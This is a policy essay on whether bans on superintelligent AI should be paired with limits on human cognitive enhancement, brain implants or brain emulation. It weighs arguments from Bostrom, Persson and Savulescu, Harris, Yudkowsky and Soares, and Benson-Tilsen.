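A ban on strong AI could outlast the danger. Bostrom points out that the people who decide are rarely very old or very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer. By the planned end date, younger officials may have replaced them and want to delay again. Public campaigns could also give superintelligence such a bad reputation that no politician would dare to propose it. A worldwide ban would be even more likely to last too long, because no country could show the others that it had built a safe system.

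Ball's point about research is more serious. If scientists need a powerful system to learn how to control one, a ban on building it also blocks the evidence needed to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly addresses this problem by letting researchers study existing models and train new ones under supervision up to its limit. But a method that works on those models might fail on a superintelligence, so researchers would probably have to exceed the limit to be sure it works. A treaty could let inspectors from rival countries supervise that work jointly, which would also reduce the danger of a monopoly.

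Ending a ban too early could be worse than ending it too late. If superintelligence would have worked as Bostrom hopes, ten unnecessary years would deprive more than 600 million people of the chance of a much longer life. That would be a terrible loss, but the survivors could still change course, whereas a premature launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. This difference justifies leaning towards a longer ban, but not an endless one, because people would keep dying and another catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

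Legislators could limit the ban's length by making it expire unless they renew it, which would require its supporters to defend it regularly. Congress already does this with the clause that blocks American trials of edited embryos, and it has renewed the clause every time. A renewal date therefore gives opponents regular chances to end a ban but does not make them likely to succeed.

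## Whether to ban human enhancement as well as AI

A legislator who supports a ban on superintelligence still has to decide whether to ban drastic human enhancement. The four possible policies are to ban both, only AI, only enhancement, or neither. Most writers discuss only one of the two technologies, so few people have openly chosen among the four policies.

### Who supports each policy

Yudkowsky and Soares would ban only AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they want to shut down the AI companies and invest much more in raising human intelligence. They are willing to work with people who would also ban enhancement, and would put off arguing about it until the danger from AI has passed. The American and British bills would also ban only AI, but they don't address enhancement, so their sponsors may or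 may not approve of it.

The 70 countries with laws against heritable editing have, roughly speaking, banned only enhancement, since no country has outlawed superintelligence. The 2002 treaty drafted by Annas and colleagues would have had the same effect.

Bostrom comes closest to the view that neither should be banned. He opposes broad bans on enhancement, and he has calculated that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence fairly soon, although he would accept a short pause just before full deployment. Castro of the ITIF opposes the American AI bill, but he does not discuss enhancement in his response to it.

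Hardly anyone has proposed banning both. Bill Joy came nearest with his appeal to scientists in 2000.

*Human enhancement ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) described a growing divide between transhumanists, who want people to be free to transform themselves radically, and bioconservatives, who oppose substantial changes to human biology. Supporters of enhancement have since divided over superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom all want people to be able to improve their minds, but they disagree about how soon anyone should build a machine that surpasses human minds.

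### The danger from faster science

Persson and Savulescu published an argument against cognitive enhancement in 2008 that does not depend on posthumans. The British philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five claims, which are in substance:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons.
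3. In a population as large as humanity, some people will want to do this unless people in general become morally better.
4. Nobody can bring about such a large moral improvement now or in the near future.
5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse, until people have effective means of moral enhancement.

They use "moral enhancement" to mean drugs, genetic changes or other biological treatments that would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. They think everyone should be required to have such treatments if they ever become safe and effective.

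If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy humanity, there would still be about 800 such people. Nearly all of them would lack the means today. Cognitive enhancement could give them the means without making any of them cleverer, because they could use what enhanced scientists discovered.

Agar and Annas fear that enhanced people would dominate everyone else. Persson and Savulescu fear an attacker who could be an ordinary person and who would threaten enhanced and unenhanced people alike. Giving everyone the same enhancement would remove the gap between the two groups, but science would advance even faster. A legal limit on individual ability would not help much either, because a million scientists who each became 10 per cent better at their work might speed up research more than a single genius could, without any of them exceeding the human range of ability.

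Harris calls the first claim absurd. He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board, and to vaccines, which have saved millions. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that a rescuer can save many lives only when something already threatens them, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They add that somebody could end all worthwhile life for ever, but nobody could secure it for ever, because another threat might arise the next day. This last point seems right, and it is the part of the first claim that their argument most needs.

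### Whether slowing enhancement would make people safer

Moral enhancement would require much new science. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton argues that holding back cognitive enhancement would therefore hold back moral enhancement, the remedy that Persson and Savulescu want.

Fenton also thinks they underrate the benefits. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a gain that is small because life is already good. Fenton replies that life is not good for people who face disease, disability or failed crops. Fenton adds that humanity's survival might depend on enhancement, since cleverer scientists could find ways to reverse climate change, and that people will almost certainly not solve the problem otherwise. This last claim is too strong, because solar power has become about 90 per cent cheaper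 since 2010 without cognitive enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton in 2011 that their argument relies on giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe, so it does not require the benefits to be small. This answers the objection about the lottery, but not the one about holding back the remedy.

Harris's main objection to delaying cognitive enhancement is that, while people wait for moral enhancement, diseases will kill many whom enhanced researchers might have saved. He regards cognitive enhancement as self-defence because it could help people deal with epidemics and asteroids. He thinks it might also make people less likely to cause disasters through incompetence, which even kinder people can do.

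He also doubts that anyone could design a good moral drug. A treatment that weakened hatred of other races might also weaken the proper revulsion people feel towards torturers. He thinks there is no virtue in doing good without the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as someone who is already good, and that nobody thinks good people lack freedom.

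They say Harris misread them on delay. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not worse overall, and had not recommended putting cognitive enhancement on hold. They want scientists to use it and to direct some of the faster research towards moral enhancement.

They are right about the wording, and it means they do not support a ban. But they also wrote in 2008 that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, so Harris's reading was understandable. Their later position also carries the risk they had warned about, because science would speed up as soon as researchers enhanced themselves, while moral enhancement might take decades. The danger would grow in the meantime.

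### Improving minds and morals together

Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that anyone can separate cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, so anyone who truly aims to enhance a person's mind must also aim at some moral improvement, and that moral improvement requires better thinking. If so, it makes little sense to forbid one kind of enhancement and require the other.

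This is a good account of what enhancement should achieve. But a law has to deal with particular products, and a company that ranks embryos by predicted IQ does not predict their wisdom. Similarly, a stimulant that improves concentration could help a poisoner as much as a doctor.

Persson and Savulescu agree that better understanding can reduce racism, and in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they argue that moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. But they still think knowledge is not enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

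*Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, which Gordon later wrote with Viola Ragonese, proposes a compromise in two stages. First, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive the best cognitive enhancements, after psychological screening. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral treatment, anyone could volunteer for it, and those who did could then receive cognitive enhancement too.

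Gordon and Ragonese admit that an enhanced researcher might be malicious, but they think a small, screened group is very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. If one person in ten million wants this, a random group of 1,000 would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person. The group would not be random, though, because dangerous people may seek out dangerous work. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

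They also accept that the enhancements could leak to the public, and consider this less dangerous than never developing moral enhancement. Their plan has a larger gap, because its conditions apply only to the people who receive enhancement. Someone who refused both treatments could still read the enhanced researchers' papers and misuse their discoveries, so the researchers would also have to keep dangerous results secret.

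The compromise also works only for adults, since an embryo cannot volunteer for a moral treatment. Drugs and implants for adults have so far produced small gains or restored lost abilities, so for now the compromise would speed up research very little.

In 2011, Persson and Savulescu listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might give huge numbers of people the power to destroy life on Earth. AI can now speed up science much more than any human enhancement can. If faster science is the danger, their argument now applies more strongly to AI than to human enhancement.

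### The plan to make people clever enough to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI and use the time to create cleverer people. They believe the alignment problem has a solution, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that sounds good. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly thought they knew how to turn lead into gold. With superintelligence, the first such mistake could kill everyone.

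Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might avoid this kind of overconfidence. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect enhanced researchers to care about other people much as everyone else does, because they would have human brains and feelings.

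Much depends on this assumption about motives. Yudkowsky and Soares reject asking an AI to solve alignment, partly because nobody could check its answer. Ordinary people would also struggle to check an answer from researchers far cleverer than themselves, so they would have to trust the researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an enhanced group might try to seize power. They think people could manage this risk if the members were visibly altruistic from the start, gained intelligence slowly and worked in a well-designed institution. These conditions are sensible for adults, but the most promising techniques work on embryos, so people would be enhanced before they could show whether they were altruistic.

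### Whether enhanced researchers would arrive in time

A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objects that a person enhanced before birth would not become an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, by which time somebody may have built AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement could not win a race against the AI companies. They say it can work only if governments stop the race first.

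The ban would then have to last for decades. If a clinic could produce greatly enhanced embryos by 2035, the children would be born in 2036, start research between 2056 and 2061, and probably need at least another ten years to solve the problem. The ban would therefore have to hold until about 2070. The AI Futures Project proposes ending its delay in 2040, when the children would be four years old.

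Even strict limits on AI research might not last that long. If they cut research only to a tenth of its present level, as Scher thinks possible, a model at the draft treaty's upper limit today could be small enough by 2070 for anyone to train without permission.

Yudkowsky thinks even a long ban on AI would fail without human enhancement. In a post that a reader reproduced in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, he wrote that he no longer expected present-day civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. If he is right, a ban that only waited for ordinary research would never meet the condition for lifting it, and enhancement is worth starting early because it takes so long.

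A *FAQ* on genetic enhancement replies that nobody should be confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two. That reply is less convincing now that AI agents do some of the AI companies' development work. The *FAQ* also proposes speeding up progress on enhancement to reduce the desire to build AGI, but this would work only if people believed in benefits that were still decades away.

### How large the gains would have to be

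Nobody knows how much intelligence it takes to solve AI alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the techniques in a table, but he admits that he made up the numbers.

Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points at most today, too few to make an average couple's child as capable as von Neumann. But a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 32 children in every million have an IQ above 160. An average gain of 7 points would raise that to between 140 and 200, depending on how much the selection narrowed the spread. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, another of Benson-Tilsen's articles, thinks an average gain of 20 or 30 points might make a significant difference to alignment. A gain of 25 points would put nearly 10,000 children in every million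 above 160. No clinic can provide that today, though several rounds of laboratory selection might.

By the same calculation, about 260,000 people with an IQ above 160 are already alive, and hardly any of them work on alignment. Governments could offer some of them jobs next year, without waiting for a new generation. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that more such people would not be enough, because even the best scientists become attached to wrong theories. They could be right, but a higher IQ might not prevent that either. Their plan needs people who are better at judging their own ideas, which embryo scores do not measure.

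### Whether cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner

One objection to human enhancement is that some enhanced people might choose to work for an AI company. Benson-Tilsen (2025) considers this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and argues that human intelligence amplification, his term for large increases in human intelligence, would still reduce the danger from AGI.

One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments starts from almost the same premise as Persson and Savulescu's. He thinks destructive results are easy to achieve, while good ones are hard and need many more ideas. For example, cutting a patient open takes only a knife, but surgery takes years of training. Persson and Savulescu infer that extra intelligence is dangerous, whereas he infers that it would mainly help people who want good results, because they are the ones who lack ideas.

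The correct inference depends on what destructive people can already do. Someone who already has a deadly virus gains little from being cleverer, while scientists trying to make a vaccine may gain a lot. But no company has built a superintelligence, so extra intelligence could help the companies trying to build one as well as the people trying to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore much stronger under an effective AI ban than without one.

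He also expects cleverer researchers to recognise that they are building something lethal. If large numbers of obviously brilliant people refused to do the work, others would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance. The record so far is mixed. Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a prohibition, but Hubinger still helps lead research at Anthropic despite warning that AI could kill everyone. A researcher can understand the danger and still work on AI for fear that a rival would otherwise build it first or less carefully. Greater intelligence alone would not remove that motive.

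Benson-Tilsen also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. If not, he says, more intelligence would probably help, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. But the answer to his question is less obvious than he suggests, since slower researchers would presumably take longer to build superintelligence, which would give everyone more time.

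He wants enhancement to be widely available so that the majority who oppose AGI can keep control of the minority who would build it. That is a good reason to avoid a small enhanced elite. But wide availability would also enhance the minority, and a secret AI project needs only a few people.

### Whether brain implants would let people keep up with AI

In 2019, Elon Musk said at a presentation by his implant company Neuralink that a fast connection between brains and computers could give people the option of merging with AI. This plan avoids the 20-year wait, because surgeons could fit the devices in adults. But companies would still need years of trials before regulators let them operate on healthy people. Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, to help a paralysed man control a computer.

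A more serious problem is that the gain may be small. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* thinks, like Zheng and Meister, that the brain is the limit, not the connection. The reader also doubts that implants could greatly enhance an adult, because much of the difference in ability between people arises while the brain is developing.

A large gain would not last long in a race either. If an implant doubled the length of hacking task a person could manage, AI would cancel the advantage in five months at the rate of progress Narayan describes. To keep pace, people would need further improvements every five months, and a brain is much harder to upgrade than a computer.

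Merging with AI is a poor substitute for a ban because implants might also make AI more capable. If an AI did most of a user's thinking, the user would have a strong reason to want a better AI. Companies could train new models on recordings of how people think.

A reader of *We have to Upgrade* suggests giving American and Chinese leaders brain implants to prove to each other that they are telling the truth about an AI treaty. No existing device can do this, and the leaders are very unlikely to agree to brain surgery to reassure a rival. Inspecting data centres is an easier way to verify a treaty.

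### Whether banning one technology would push effort into the other

Benson-Tilsen expects people to want AGI less if human geniuses can cure diseases and invent new technology instead. If he is right, a ban on enhancement would remove an alternative to AI and make an AI ban harder to keep. A ban on AI, in turn, could send money and talented people into enhancement.

AI and human enhancement are not close substitutes, however. A company wants AI because it can own the system, copy it and put it to work within months. It cannot own or copy an enhanced scientist, and it would have to wait two decades to hire one. If a government banned superintelligence, most investors would probably turn to less powerful AI, which would remain legal and use the same chips and engineers.

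Human enhancement is such a tiny field that even a small shift of money could transform it. If an AI ban diverted $3 billion to editing embryos, the field would gain about 100 times what the startup Preventive has raised. A legislator who fears posthumans should therefore decide on the rules for enhancement before passing an AI ban. Someone who shares the hopes of Yudkowsky and Soares might welcome the extra money.

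There is less evidence for a shift in the other direction. Many countries have restricted heritable editing for decades, but AI grew because chips and methods improved. When Grifo could not do his fertility experiment in America, he sponsored it in China instead of changing fields. Pressure to lift the AI ban would probably come later, after it had been in place for a long time. If making people cleverer were the main hope of solving alignment and the law forbade it, officials might feel they had to end the AI ban to make any progress.

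Governments might also compete over enhancement once a treaty stopped them from competing over AI. This contest would be much slower, so rivals would have years to notice the first enhanced children and negotiate. But they could not end it by destroying equipment, as they could end an AI race by destroying chips.

### Where brain emulations would belong

It may be unclear which of the two bans would cover brain emulation. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, a reader quotes a footnote saying that Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human cognition before anyone attempts alignment, for example through "uploading", another name for emulation. They therefore count it as enhancement. In the discussion of *We have to Upgrade*, the sceptic about implants instead calls emulation "an alternative path to AGI".

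The existing bills and the possible bans on enhancement would treat an emulation very differently depending on how fast it ran and how many copies of it existed.

| Rule | One copy at human speed | Thousands of copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| British draft, based on power to defeat the state | Allowed | Forbidden if together they could defeat the state |
| American bill as introduced, if it counts an emulation as AI | Probably allowed, since it only equals its original | Forbidden if they could disempower humanity, or if doing the same work faster counts as exceeding human performance |
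| Ban on heritable changes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on raising a person beyond the human range | Allowed | Unclear, since the original person has not changed |

The American summary of 3 September covered AI that matches human performance, so it might have outlawed even a single slow copy of a very able person.

A more immediate problem for Yudkowsky and Soares is the British draft's rule against automated AI research. Suppose a laboratory emulated a brilliant scientist and asked the copies to solve alignment. If the copies chose their own hypotheses and trained their own test models, the project would probably be illegal, because the draft would treat each copy as an AI system with material autonomy. The laboratory could argue that the copies were persons and had approved every stage themselves. Parliament would have to decide whether to accept that argument, and accepting it would create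 a large loophole for anyone who could present an AI as a copied human.

Emulation research could also lead to dangerous AI before anyone managed to emulate a brain. To copy a brain, scientists might have to discover how parts of it process information, and an AI company could use those discoveries to design an AGI. A ban on AI research that exempted brain science as medicine would not cover that research.

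There may be some time to settle the question. One reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a prediction market that gave emulation a 48 per cent chance by 2039, but another replies that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

A separate licence for emulations would work better than treating them as either AI or human enhancement. Lawmakers could limit how fast emulations run and how many copies are made, and keep the underlying brain research under the same supervision as AI research. If a copy could feel and wanted to live, the law would also need to stop its owner from deleting it.
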